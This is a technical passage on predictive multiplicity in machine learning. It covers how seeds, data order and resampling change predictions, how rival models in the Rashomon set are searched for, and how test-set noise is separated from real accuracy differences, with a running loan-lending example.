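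Jordan replicated the main result and found that it depends on the length of training. In runs of 4 epochs, varying only the initial weights produced 26% less variance in accuracy than varying everything. From about 32 epochs onward, varying any single source of randomness produced about the full variance. Jordan also multiplied a single weight by 1.001 and compared the resulting model with one trained without that change. After short training, such pairs disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of the test images, while pairs with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. After 128 epochs, the two disagreement rates were 5.14% and 5.19%.

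Training length could explain why some experiments found large differences between sources of variation, since small differences between models have less time to grow in a short run. But this explanation is only plausible for the CIFAR-10 results of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, because Jordan did not rerun their setup.

Some of the conflict comes from measuring different things. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict income from US census data, with 50 runs per condition, and measured the gap between women and men in true and false positive rates. They found that this gap depended mainly on data order and hardly at all on initial weights. Runs with the same data order but different initial weights had nearly the same gap at each epoch (an average correlation of about 0.94), because the gap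 depends heavily on the last few batches, which are identical in runs that share a data order. A developer can widen or narrow the gap by choosing the data order for a single epoch, with little effect on overall accuracy.

This finding is compatible with high churn from initial weights, because two models can have the same gap between women and men and still approve different people. To measure how stable a fairness score is, an auditor should vary the data order or track the score from epoch to epoch within one run, a substitute that Ganesh and colleagues propose because it takes less compute. The substitute gives little information about whether an individual's prediction would change.

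### Fewer near-best models, but more conflict among them

Churn compares all runs, including some that are noticeably worse than others. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) looked only at the empirical Rashomon set, which is the set of trained models that fall within the error tolerance. They trained pools of 100 models, varying only the initial weights, only the data order, only dropout, or all three. They did this for five datasets and four batch sizes, with tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

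On the three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights often gave fewer near-best models but more ambiguity among them. At the smallest batch size on ISOLET, a set of recordings of spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 points when initial weights varied, 1.2 when data order varied and 0.9 when dropout varied. The wider spread left fewer models close to the best one, but those models disagreed about more cases. The smaller sets would have had less ambiguity if all else had been equal, which strengthens the evidence that varying initial weights increases disagreement.

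You can't reliably judge how much near-best models disagree by counting them. A hundred accurate models trained from the same initial weights may mostly agree, while a much smaller set trained from different initial weights may disagree more often.

On the two image datasets, the sources differed much less, which is closer to what Summers and Dinneen found. Apicella and colleagues used a different kind of network for images, so they say they can't tell whether the data or the network explains the contrast. The learning rate might also explain it. It was 0.001 for the tabular networks and 0.1 for the image networks, and Fort and colleagues had found that initial weights matter more when the learning rate is too low.

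The design also has a weakness. Apicella and colleagues used seed 0 for every source they held fixed, so every model in the data-order and dropout pools started from the same initial weights. On the Waveform dataset, both of those pools averaged 83.2% accuracy at the smallest batch size, against 84.5% when the initial weights varied. Perhaps seed 0 happened to give slightly worse initial weights than average. Summers and Dinneen noticed the same problem in their own design, repeated some experiments with other fixed seeds, and reached the same general conclusions. Anyone using this design should also repeat some experiments with other fixed seeds.

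Apicella and colleagues also checked how many runs are enough to estimate the share of models that are near-best. They repeatedly drew random samples from their pools and recorded how much the estimate varied. All figures are in percentage points:

| Number of models | Standard deviation (median setting) | Standard deviation (75th percentile) | Distance from the full-pool estimate (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
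| 10 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 75 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

Using ten times as many models reduces the standard deviation only about threefold. An estimate from ten models is also likely to be too high, because the best of ten is usually worse than the best of 100, so a larger share of models falls within the tolerance. The table applies to the share of near-best models, not to churn or ambiguity, and Apicella and colleagues warn that 100 models may not be enough in other settings.

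### Changing the training data

Varying the seed shows which other models the lender could have got from its existing records, while varying the training sample shows which it might have got from a different set of past borrowers. Varying the sample can matter more, since Parikh cites Bouthillier and colleagues, who found that the way researchers split their data often adds more variance than the random seed. Changing the sample also affects models whose training depends little or not at all on a random seed, such as the COMPAS logistic regressions.

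A bootstrap resample changes much of the training set. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson (2021) removed only one example. They define leave-one-out unfairness for a person as the worst-case probability that the person's prediction changes when one other record is removed from the training set. They fixed the initial weights and all other seeds and turned off the randomness in GPU arithmetic, so that retraining on unchanged data would give the same model.

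In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000. When the training data included a 39-year-old male service worker, the model predicted with 87% confidence that a 51-year-old self-employed woman earned more than $50,000. After retraining without his record, it predicted that she did not. The two people had no obvious connection, and removing his record changed 603 predictions in total.

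Black and Fredrikson then removed 100 records, one at a time, and counted the people whose prediction changed at least once. The share was about 7% on a German credit dataset and about 10% on Adult. On most datasets, many of the affected people had predictions with over 90% confidence. On a face-matching task, the share was about 77% after only 25 removals, although a typical single removal changed about 12% of predictions. The face-matching figures are less reliable because the program still chose pairs of faces at random during training. All of these shares would grow with more removals, for the same reason that ambiguity grows with more models.

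Linear models were much steadier, except on faces, where they also performed badly. When a linear model's prediction did change, the person's score was nearly always close to the threshold.

Black and Fredrikson suggest that deep networks are too sensitive to individual training examples. The one-bit experiments suggest a simpler explanation, which is that removing a record changes at least one batch and therefore the weights slightly, and unstable training can amplify that difference whatever the record contained. The 603 changed predictions show that the outcome was arbitrary, but not that the service worker's record carried any information about the people affected. Testing that would require training many models with the record and many without it, using different seeds, and checking whether the average prediction changed.

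The same problem affects bootstrap experiments with neural networks. A developer who fixes the seed and resamples the data will measure the effect of the new data and the instability of training together. Training several seeds on each of several resamples separates them. Suppose that, for one case, a fraction p of seeds predict "repay" on a given resample. Two runs on the same resample disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and averaging over resamples and cases gives the churn from seeds alone. Pairs of runs that differ in both seed and resample have higher churn, and with two labels the difference is exactly

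churn (different data) − churn (same data) = 2 × average variance of p across resamples

If runs on the same data disagree on 10% of cases and runs on different resamples disagree on 16%, resampling adds six percentage points to the churn caused by seeds.

### Which causes more data removes

Parikh's distinction between statistical, structural and procedural causes of disagreement helps to interpret such results. Statistical causes come from having a finite, noisy sample, and more data reduces their effect. For a given class of models, the uncertainty about how well each model will do on new cases shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data roughly halves it. Models that looked equally good then become distinguishable.

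Collecting more records of the same kind does not remove structural causes of disagreement, such as separate minima of the loss or an unrecorded variable. If two borrowers have the same income and debts but one is about to lose a job, a million more records of income and debts will not help a model tell them apart. The lender would need a new measurement, an experiment or a further assumption.

Procedural causes are the developer's choices and limits, such as random initial weights, stopping training early or allowing only simple models. Better algorithms or a broader class of models could reduce them in principle, but more data does not address them directly.

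Experiments that vary the seed do not separate procedural causes of disagreement from structural ones. A new seed produces a different model both because the procedure starts from a different point and because the loss has more than one good minimum where training can end. Summers and Dinneen trained linear models whose loss had no separate minima, and changing the initial weights had almost no effect.

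Existing comparisons also make it hard to tell how much a neural network would benefit from more data. Black and Fredrikson found about the same instability on their largest dataset as on their smallest, but the largest contained pictures of clothes and the smallest contained credit records. A lender can get better evidence by training several models on a quarter of its records, several on half and several on all of them, then measuring the churn at each size. If churn falls steadily, more records will probably reduce it further. If it levels off, the lender should look instead at how it trains the models and what it records about borrowers.

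## Searching for equally good models that reruns miss

The lender can change the seed and resample its records, but every run still returns a model that its training procedure tends to produce. The Rashomon set also contains models that this procedure would almost never return. Some of them may reverse the prediction for a borrower on whom all the reruns agree, and the lender has to search deliberately to find them.

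### Why reruns give a lower bound

Suppose 50 reruns are all within the tolerance, and for 20% of borrowers at least one rerun disagrees with the reference model. Ambiguity is then at least 20%. The lender can't rule out conflicts among the other 80%, because a model it has not trained may disagree with the reference model about them.

On the COMPAS arrest data, the full search by Marx and colleagues found ambiguity of 44% and discrepancy of 17%, compared with 10% and 7% among 1,100 logistic regressions. Those regressions all minimised the same loss on the same data and differed only in how strongly they penalised large weights. The full search counted any linear classifier within the tolerance, whatever procedure might have produced it. Marx and colleagues conclude that a pool of retrained models can reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

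### Setting the error tolerance

Before searching, the developer has to decide how much worse than the reference model another model can be and still count as equally good. Marx and colleagues recommend a tolerance large enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in deployment. A confidence interval for the reference model's error on new cases gives a suitable tolerance. The developer can get one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test cases many times, recomputing the model's error each time and measuring the spread. Watson-Daniels and colleagues also suggest using generalization bounds, which are mathematical guarantees about the worst error to expect on new cases.

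For a model with 20% error on n test cases, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which gives a 95% interval of about ±2.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases and ±0.8 with 10,000. With the lender's ten borrowers it would be ±25 points, a tolerance wide enough to admit models little better than a coin flip.

The developer must also choose which data to measure the error on. Marx and colleagues use the training data, which is reasonable for their linear models because training and test error were close (32.7% and 33.4% on the COMPAS arrest data). Many neural networks make almost no training errors, so measuring error on the training data would exclude hardly any of them. Banerjee and colleagues define the set by test error instead.

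Instead of a fixed tolerance, forecasters can use the Model Confidence Set of Hansen and colleagues (2011), which *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) discusses. This method excludes a model only when there is enough evidence that it is inferior, so a small test set will leave many models in the set.

Some researchers choose the tolerance for convenience. In one experiment in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was 77.6% accurate. In other experiments, they set the tolerance so that at least 200 of 2,000 trained models qualified. Tolerances chosen this way are fine for comparing search methods, but few lenders would consider a 68% accurate model as good as a 78% accurate one.

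### How a looser tolerance changes the answer

Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, worked out how disagreement grows with the tolerance when nothing restricts the type of model. They treat any assignment of yes or no to N people as a model, which gives 2^N models. The best of these predicts the likelier outcome for each person. If a person has probability p of repaying, reversing that person's prediction lowers the expected accuracy by

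|2p − 1| / N

Reversing a prediction leaves the expected error rate unchanged at p = 0.5 and raises it by 0.8/N at p = 0.9. An assignment belongs to the Rashomon set if its reversals together raise the expected error rate by no more than ε.

This set grows extremely fast as the tolerance increases. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 2 percentage points increased the number of qualifying assignments from about 5 × 10⁶⁵ to 6 × 10¹¹⁹. At 2 points, an assignment drawn at random from the set differed from the best one on about 12% of people. On two larger datasets, the figures were 7% and 5%.

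The tolerance also affects who is exposed. For large N, the share of the set that reverses a person's prediction approaches

1 / (1 + exp(C · |2p − 1|))

where C falls as the tolerance rises. In the German data, at a tolerance of 0.1 points, hardly any models reversed the prediction for someone with p below 0.4 or above 0.6. At 2 points, the reversals reached people with p anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. A lender that reports one tolerance can therefore make the disagreement look like a problem of borderline cases or a much wider one, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

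### The linear model that disagrees most

To compute discrepancy exactly, Marx and colleagues turn the search into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the weights of a new linear classifier h and, for each training case, a number aᵢ that is 1 if h agrees with the reference model h₀ and 0 if it disagrees. The program is

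minimise Σ aᵢ, subject to error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε

Each disagreement raises the error by 1/n if the reference was right about that case and lowers it by 1/n if the reference was wrong. The solver therefore looks for weights that change as many predictions as possible while keeping these increases and decreases nearly balanced. Other constraints tie each aᵢ to the weights, which limits the solver to patterns of disagreement that some straight-line boundary produces.

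The solver fixes some of the aᵢ, calculates the best result still possible, and discards the branch if that result cannot beat the best model found so far. If it finishes, the discrepancy is exact for the training data. If time runs out, the most conflicting model found gives a lower bound on the discrepancy, and the solver also returns a proven upper bound. Marx and colleagues ran the program for increasing tolerances, starting each search from the previous solution. They allowed six hours per dataset for the whole discrepancy curve on an ordinary processor.

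### One search per person

Ambiguity needs a different program, because the model that conflicts with the reference may differ from person to person. For each person, Marx and colleagues find the most accurate linear classifier that reverses that person's prediction. Suppose the reference model approves borrower 17 and has 20% error, and the most accurate classifier that rejects her has 20.3% error. Borrower 17 then counts towards ambiguity at every tolerance of 0.3 percentage points or more. Once the lender has calculated this difference in error for everyone, it can draw the complete ambiguity curve without further searches.

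This requires solving one integer program per person. The time limit was again six hours per dataset, which allows about five seconds for each of the roughly 4,300 training cases in the COMPAS arrest data. The largest dataset had about 92,000 training cases, which leaves a quarter of a second each, so the solver may well return bounds there instead of exact answers.

The competing models this search finds can look ordinary. For one defendant who was predicted to be rearrested by the reference model, the search found a linear model that predicted the opposite. The two models had the same training and test error to one decimal place and differed on hardly any other predictions. Their weights differed, however, with being 25 or younger adding 10.3 points to the score in the new model and 0.5 in the reference model.

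For risk scores, Watson-Daniels and colleagues force a large change in the score instead of a reversed prediction. Suppose the reference model puts a borrower's risk of default at 30%, and a change of 20 percentage points counts as a conflict. The lender refits the model twice, once with the borrower's risk held at or below 10% and once at or above 50%, and checks whether either refit stays within the tolerance. For logistic regression these are convex problems, which have no separate local minima and are much easier to solve than integer programs. The resulting ambiguity is exact if the tolerance applies to the loss, but a lower bound if it applies to another measure, such as how well the model ranks borrowers. Computing discrepancy still requires an integer program.

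### Listing every small decision tree

A decision tree sorts people by a sequence of questions and gives everyone who reaches the same end point, or leaf, the same label. TreeFARMS, a program by Xin and colleagues (2022), lists the whole Rashomon set of sparse trees for data in which every feature is a yes-or-no question. It scores each tree by

accuracy − λ × number of leaves

The penalty λ keeps the list finite. In the COMPAS experiment of Frohnapfel and colleagues, λ was 0.01, and the best tree had three leaves, 65.4% accuracy and a score of 0.624. With a tolerance of 0.05, a tree needed a score of at least 0.574 to be listed. A tree with more than 42 leaves would score below that even if it made no errors.

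The list of more than two million trees is exact, but only for this score and this type of tree. The tolerance also mixes accuracy with size, so it allows both a three-leaf tree that is five percentage points less accurate than the best one and an eight-leaf tree that is equally accurate. Always guessing the more common label was right 53.7% of the time, so the three-leaf tree loses over two-fifths of the best tree's advantage over guessing.

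### Sampling around a trained neural network

Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a large neural network, so practical methods start from one trained network and search near it. In weight perturbation, the developer changes the weights slightly, measures the error, and keeps the new network if the error is within the tolerance. The changes can be random, or the developer can choose them to push one person's score up or down until the error reaches the tolerance.

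Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, generate the candidates by applying dropout to the trained network. Each random dropout pattern gives a different model, and they keep the models that pass the error check. Both methods train the network only once, then evaluate each candidate once on the data.

In the earlier two-parameter model, all weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, but a dropout search can miss some of them. Suppose the trained weights are (0.5, 0.5). When dropout at a rate of one half removes one weight, it doubles the other, which gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). Both fit perfectly, but neither has a negative output for the new input (0, 1), whereas the equally good model (1.5, −0.5) outputs −0.5. A perturbation aimed at that input could reach this model by raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount,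 while most random changes would spoil the fit.

| Method | Models it covers | Quality of the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program for discrepancy | Linear classifiers | Exact if the solver finishes, otherwise upper and lower bounds | One hard search per tolerance |
| Integer program for ambiguity | Linear classifiers | Exact if the solver finishes, otherwise upper and lower bounds | One hard search per person, for all tolerances |
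| Refitting with a forced score | Logistic regression and other convex problems | Exact ambiguity for a tolerance on the loss | A few ordinary fits per person |
| TreeFARMS | Sparse trees on yes-or-no features | Complete list | Storing and using millions of trees |
| Weight perturbation or dropout | Neural networks | Lower bound | One training run and many evaluations |
| Retraining with varied data and settings | Any | Lower bound | One training run per model |

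A search may return more models than a lender can keep running. Hsu and Calmon give a greedy algorithm that picks a small subset covering most of the variation in scores.

### How close a few hundred retrained models can come

Frohnapfel and colleagues tested whether a developer can skip the special search. They found the most accurate model, trained many others while varying the data and the settings, and kept those within the tolerance. For each person, they computed a conflict ratio, which is the share of models that give the less common prediction and ranges from 0 to 0.5.

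They first used artificial data in which half of the test points came from a region where the label was a coin flip. A working method should give those points a conflict ratio near 0.5 and the rest a ratio of 0. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same sample with varied depths, splitting rules and seeds badly underestimated the conflict, while two hundred trees trained on bootstrap samples came much closer.

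They found the same pattern when predicting employment from US census survey data, using 253 trees per method. Training every tree on the same sample revealed the least conflict. Bootstrapping found more cases where at least 40% of the models were in the minority than drawing a new sample for every tree did. But bootstrapping may overstate how much the model a developer would deploy could vary, because the bootstraps contained 2,800 or 4,200 records and the new samples 7,000, and models trained on less data tend to vary more.

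The comparison with TreeFARMS is the strongest evidence because the true ambiguity can be calculated from its full list of trees. On COMPAS, ambiguity was 48% across 500 retrained trees and 52% across the more than two million trees on the full list. Retraining also gave fairly close underestimates on a student dropout dataset and a European social survey.

This seems to conflict with the COMPAS result of Marx and colleagues, whose 1,100 models found less than a quarter of the ambiguity. The most likely explanation is that those models all used the same data. But the two experiments also used different types of model and different tolerances, and small trees are an easy case. The COMPAS version in the tree experiment had 12 yes-or-no features, so its 6,907 people had at most 4,096 combinations of answers, and a tree with a few leaves treats large groups of them alike. For a neural network,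 nobody has a complete list of equally good models to check a few hundred reruns against. Frohnapfel and colleagues warn that a conflict ratio of zero may only mean that the set of models was not varied enough.

### When multiplicity widens a prediction interval

When models predict a number, such as a borrower's income next year, people can compare the models' disagreement with the uncertainty of the outcome itself. Conformal prediction expresses that uncertainty for a single model by using its errors on held-out cases to build an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The interval does not account for other models the developer could have chosen.

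Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Model Multiplicity Affect Prediction Intervals?*, define a Rashomon prediction interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest prediction that any model in the Rashomon set gives for a case. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, had already used Rashomon sets to build confidence intervals for properties of a model, including its prediction for one person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a similar, earlier interval by Coker, Rudin and King that allows for any reasonable choice of model. Nguyen and colleagues combine their interval with the conformal interval and ask when the result is wider than the conformal interval alone.

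They answer this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, when the features follow a normal distribution. The critical tolerance is

ε* = Θ(σ²/p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, p is the number of features, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Below this tolerance the combined interval is as wide as the ordinary conformal one. Above it, the choice of model dominates.

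A rough calculation explains the threshold. If the features are independent with variance 1, and we ignore the penalty, a model whose weights lie at distance d from the best weights has a mean squared error that is higher by d². A tolerance of ε therefore allows a distance of √ε. A typical person's feature vector has length √p, so the prediction for that person can move by up to √(εp). This exceeds the typical noise σ when ε is larger than σ²/p.

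Suppose there are 25 features and the noise in income has a standard deviation of $10,000. With income measured in thousands of dollars, the best mean squared error is 100 and the threshold is about 4. A prediction can move by up to $5,000 either way with a tolerance of 1, which is small compared with the noise, and by up to $20,000 with a tolerance of 16.

On six standard datasets, the usual tolerances all fell below the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that multiplicity can't be seen in the prediction intervals of typical regressions on tabular data. The models can still disagree, however. If the lender requires a predicted income of $40,000, a $5,000 shift in the prediction can decide an application even though it hardly affects the interval for the borrower's actual income.

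Finding the ends of the interval is feasible for convex problems such as ridge regression. For ensembles of trees it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Nguyen and colleagues prove that random sampling does not solve this problem, because the models with extreme predictions occupy too small a part of the set. Likewise, in the income example, a model drawn at random from those within a tolerance of 1 typically moves a given person's prediction by about $1,000, although the most extreme one moves it by $5,000. Ambiguity is easier to measure because any model that puts the case on the other side of the cutoff counts, which may be why a few hundred trees were enough on COMPAS.

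### Which rivals should count

Researchers disagree about whether a model found only by such a search is evidence of arbitrariness. Ganesh and colleagues describe the Rashomon set as the models that pass the selection criteria and are therefore likely to be deployed. On that view, counting a model that an optimiser built to reverse one borrower's prediction exaggerates the problem, because that model never had a realistic chance of being used to score the borrower. Frohnapfel and colleagues make a related point about TreeFARMS, which gives every tree on its list equal weight, whereas retraining mostly produces trees that would occur in practice.

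Dai and colleagues report numbers that support this objection. In large datasets, almost every model in their unrestricted set performs about as badly as the tolerance allows. When they trained logistic regressions in the usual ways, the qualifying models used on average only 40%, 15% and 2% of the tolerance on the three datasets. Ambiguity also becomes meaningless without some restriction on the models. Reversing one person's prediction lowers accuracy by at most 1/N, where N is the number of people. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, each person's prediction is therefore reversed by some model in the set, and ambiguity is 100%.

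Marx and colleagues consider a person who contests a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. The lender can't justify the rejection by its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would approve the applicant, no matter how that model was found. Dai and colleagues argue that companies can obtain unusual models. A company that trains only linear models has chosen to do so, and it could use more flexible ones or change its cutoffs.

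The second argument is stronger when accuracy is the lender's only justification, but it does not show that the rejection was a matter of luck. If 500 varied reruns all reject an applicant and a search finds one equally accurate linear model that approves her, she was very unlikely to be approved, and the lender should not describe her rejection as random. The lender still owes her a reason for preferring its model to the linear one.

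The lender can give such a reason by stating its other requirements before it searches. Ganesh and colleagues define the Rashomon set with several performance measures at once, each with its own tolerance, and the integer programs of Marx and colleagues can include additional constraints on a model's form and predictions. A lender could require every rival to be linear, to have similar error rates for men and women, and to approve about as many people. A rival that meets all these requirements is hard to dismiss as contrived, even if no training run would have produced it.

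## Telling noise on the test set from a real difference between models

Suppose the lender retrains its model 20 times and tests every version on the same 1,000 borrowers. The average accuracy is 80% and the best is 82%, so the lender is inclined to deploy the best version. That version may be better at predicting repayment in general, or it may just have got more of these particular borrowers right, in which case it will do no better than the others on the next 1,000. The lender cares about true accuracy, which is the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited supply of new cases from the same source.

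### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

Jordan trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths, using a different seed each time. After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Some runs scored above 95%, making over 10% fewer errors than the average run, which a researcher could easily present as an improvement.

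To check whether the difference between networks was real, Jordan split the test images into two halves and compared each network's scores on them. Given the spread of scores, the top quarter of networks on the first half must have beaten the average there by roughly a quarter of a point. On the second half, those same networks beat the average by 0.02 points. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

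After only 4 epochs of training, however, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some of them really were better.

### Errors as separate coin flips

A network's luck on one half of the test set does not carry over to the other half because its successes on different images are almost independent. For example, after 64 epochs, 36.2% of the networks classified test image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

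A run's test score therefore behaves like the result of 10,000 separate coin flips, each with its own bias. If a share εᵢ of runs get case i wrong, and the errors are independent, the variance of the test error over n cases is

variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Cases that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to the sum. For the 64-epoch networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

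The same quantity can be written in terms of churn. With two labels, two runs disagree on case i with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), so

variance = churn / (2n)

With more than two labels, this is an upper limit, because two runs can both be wrong and still predict different labels, and such disagreements do not affect the scores.

If two of the lender's runs disagree on 20% of the 1,000 borrowers, the formula gives √(0.2/2,000), or 1 point. The best of 20 equally good models would then score about 1.9 points above the average by luck. The lender's 82% is very close to what it should expect if none of its models is better than the others.

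To compare two models, the lender can ignore the cases on which they agree. Suppose they disagree on 200 borrowers, and the first model is right about 110 of them and the second about 90. The first model scores 2 points higher. But if each were equally likely to be right about a disputed borrower, a gap at least that large would occur in roughly one comparison in six.

### Measuring the real difference

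When some runs really are better, they tend to do better on many cases at once. The errors are then no longer independent, and the scores spread out more than the coin-flip formula allows. Jordan proves that this excess, with a small correction, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

real variance = n/(n − 1) × (measured variance − coin-flip variance)

The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. The BERT models are two sizes of a 2018 language model, and Jordan fine-tuned each size 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases.

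| Training procedure | Spread of test scores | Estimated spread of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

For the 64-epoch networks, about 95% of the variance in test scores was noise. A thousand runs of a larger network on ImageNet gave almost the same real spread, 0.034 points. (The real spread was several times larger on test images that differed in kind from the training images.)

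Most of BERT-base's apparent instability is also noise. Choosing the 15% of its runs that scored best on the validation set, a separate set of labelled examples kept for such choices, gained only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-large, almost all of the spread between runs is real. Dodge and colleagues had earlier recommended fine-tuning BERT many times and keeping the best run. On these figures, doing so helps with BERT-large but makes little difference with BERT-base.

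A large change in the spread of true accuracy can also barely show in the spread of test scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the 64-epoch networks from its best value, the standard deviation of the test scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in true accuracy rose fivefold.

The lender can use the same subtraction on its 20 runs. If their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and churn accounts for 1 point, the real spread is about √(2.5² − 1²), or 2.3 points. Picking a good run is then worthwhile. With 20 runs, the measured standard deviation is uncertain by about 16%. That is precise enough to detect instability like BERT-large's, but far too imprecise to detect a real spread of 0.033 points, though a spread that small hardly matters in practice. A lender that picks the best run should test it on fresh cases before quoting its accuracy,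 since part of its lead is luck.

### Why disagreement is often close to the error rate

Churn can range from zero to twice the error rate, but between neural networks it is often close to the error rate. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) found this for pairs of models, including neural networks and decision trees, trained on separate samples of the same data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that it nearly holds when both networks train on the same data and only the seed differs.

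Nakkiran and Bansal found that the error rate and the rate of disagreement between runs matched on average but not case by case. They therefore rejected a simple explanation for the match, that every case is either easy enough for all runs to get right or so hard that runs guess at random. A random guess is equally likely to match the true label and another random guess, so under that explanation the two rates would be equal for every case.

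Jiang and colleagues explain the match by a property they call class-wise calibration. It holds if, among the inputs that a fraction q of runs assign to a class, a fraction q truly belong to that class. Take 100 borrowers for each of whom 70% of runs predict repayment. Under class-wise calibration, 70 of them repay and 30 default. A run is wrong about each repayer with probability 0.3 and about each defaulter with probability 0.7, so it makes

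70 × 0.3 + 30 × 0.7 = 42 errors

on average. Two runs disagree about each borrower with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42, which gives 42 disagreements. For a general q, both rates are

2q(1 − q)

The error rate and the disagreement rate are equal at every value of q, so they are equal over the whole population. They differ for each borrower in the example, because a repayer has an error rate of 30% and a defaulter has one of 70%, while both have a disagreement rate of 42%.

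Replacing churn with error in the variance formula gives the version that Jordan proves for two classes:

variance of test accuracy ≈ error / (2n)

This estimate leaves out any real differences between runs. For a model with 6% error on 10,000 test cases, it gives a run-to-run standard deviation of √(0.06/20,000), or 0.17 percentage points. The more familiar binomial formula, √(0.06 × 0.94/10,000), gives 0.24 points. That figure is too high for this purpose because the formula assumes all cases are equally likely to go wrong, whereas most cases come out the same in every run.

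Jordan tested the new formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way. The formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation in spread between tasks. With all ten classes, the theory gives only a range. For the 64-epoch networks, which had an error rate of 5.58%, calibration and independent errors together imply a standard deviation between 0.07 and 0.17 percentage points. The measured value was 0.15.

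### Where the match breaks down

The experiments of Bhojanapalli and colleagues were about reducing churn, but their baseline results also provide an independent check:

| Dataset and network | Error | Churn between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ResNet-56 | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers), LeNet5 | 12.8% | 14.3% |
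| ImageNet, ResNet-v2-50 | 24.0% | 15.2% |
| iNaturalist (species photographs), ResNet-v2-50 | 39.0% | 27.0% |

Error and disagreement match closely in the first three rows and fairly well in the fourth. On ImageNet and iNaturalist, the runs agree with each other much more often than they are right. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a measure of calibration error, so by that measure the calibration error on ImageNet must be at least 8.8 points.

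Incomplete fitting may be the reason. According to *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), the experiments that established the match used models trained until they made no errors on the training data. Training on ImageNet often stops well short of that. A model that fits every training label also fits the mislabelled and ambiguous examples, and the ones that influence a new prediction vary from run to run. Models that don't fit such examples so closely will agree more often across runs, including on wrong answers.

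For some procedures, churn does not match the error rate at all. Linear models hardly change with the seed, so their churn is near zero whatever their error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal found that random forests and other ensembles also fail to reproduce the noise in their training labels, because voting picks the most common answer.

Even in favourable conditions, sharing the training data lowers disagreement somewhat. Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks per condition, each on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When both the data and the initial weights differed, average error was 33.6% and disagreement was 34.8%. When only the order of the data differed, error was 33.5% and disagreement was 30.2%, and the calibration error was more than twice as large.

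*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same match between disagreement and error by dividing error into bias and variance. Bias measures how far the runs' average vote is from the true label, and variance measures how far single runs are from that average vote. Expected disagreement equals the variance, and expected error equals half the sum of variance and squared bias. Expected disagreement therefore equals expected error only when variance equals squared bias.

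### Estimating accuracy without labels

If churn equalled error, the lender could estimate its error rate on this month's applicants by running two models on the applications and counting how often they disagree, without waiting years to see who defaults. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular. The estimate is guaranteed only if the runs are calibrated on the new applicants, and checking that requires the labels the lender lacks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they think calibration is a fair assumption when the new cases resemble the training data.

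Kirsch and Gal also tested the assumption, with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Calibration was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet images of the same ten classes. The estimate is therefore least reliable on the images where a developer would most want it. However, the actual gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement, so calibration error does not fully explain why disagreement estimates error as well as it does.

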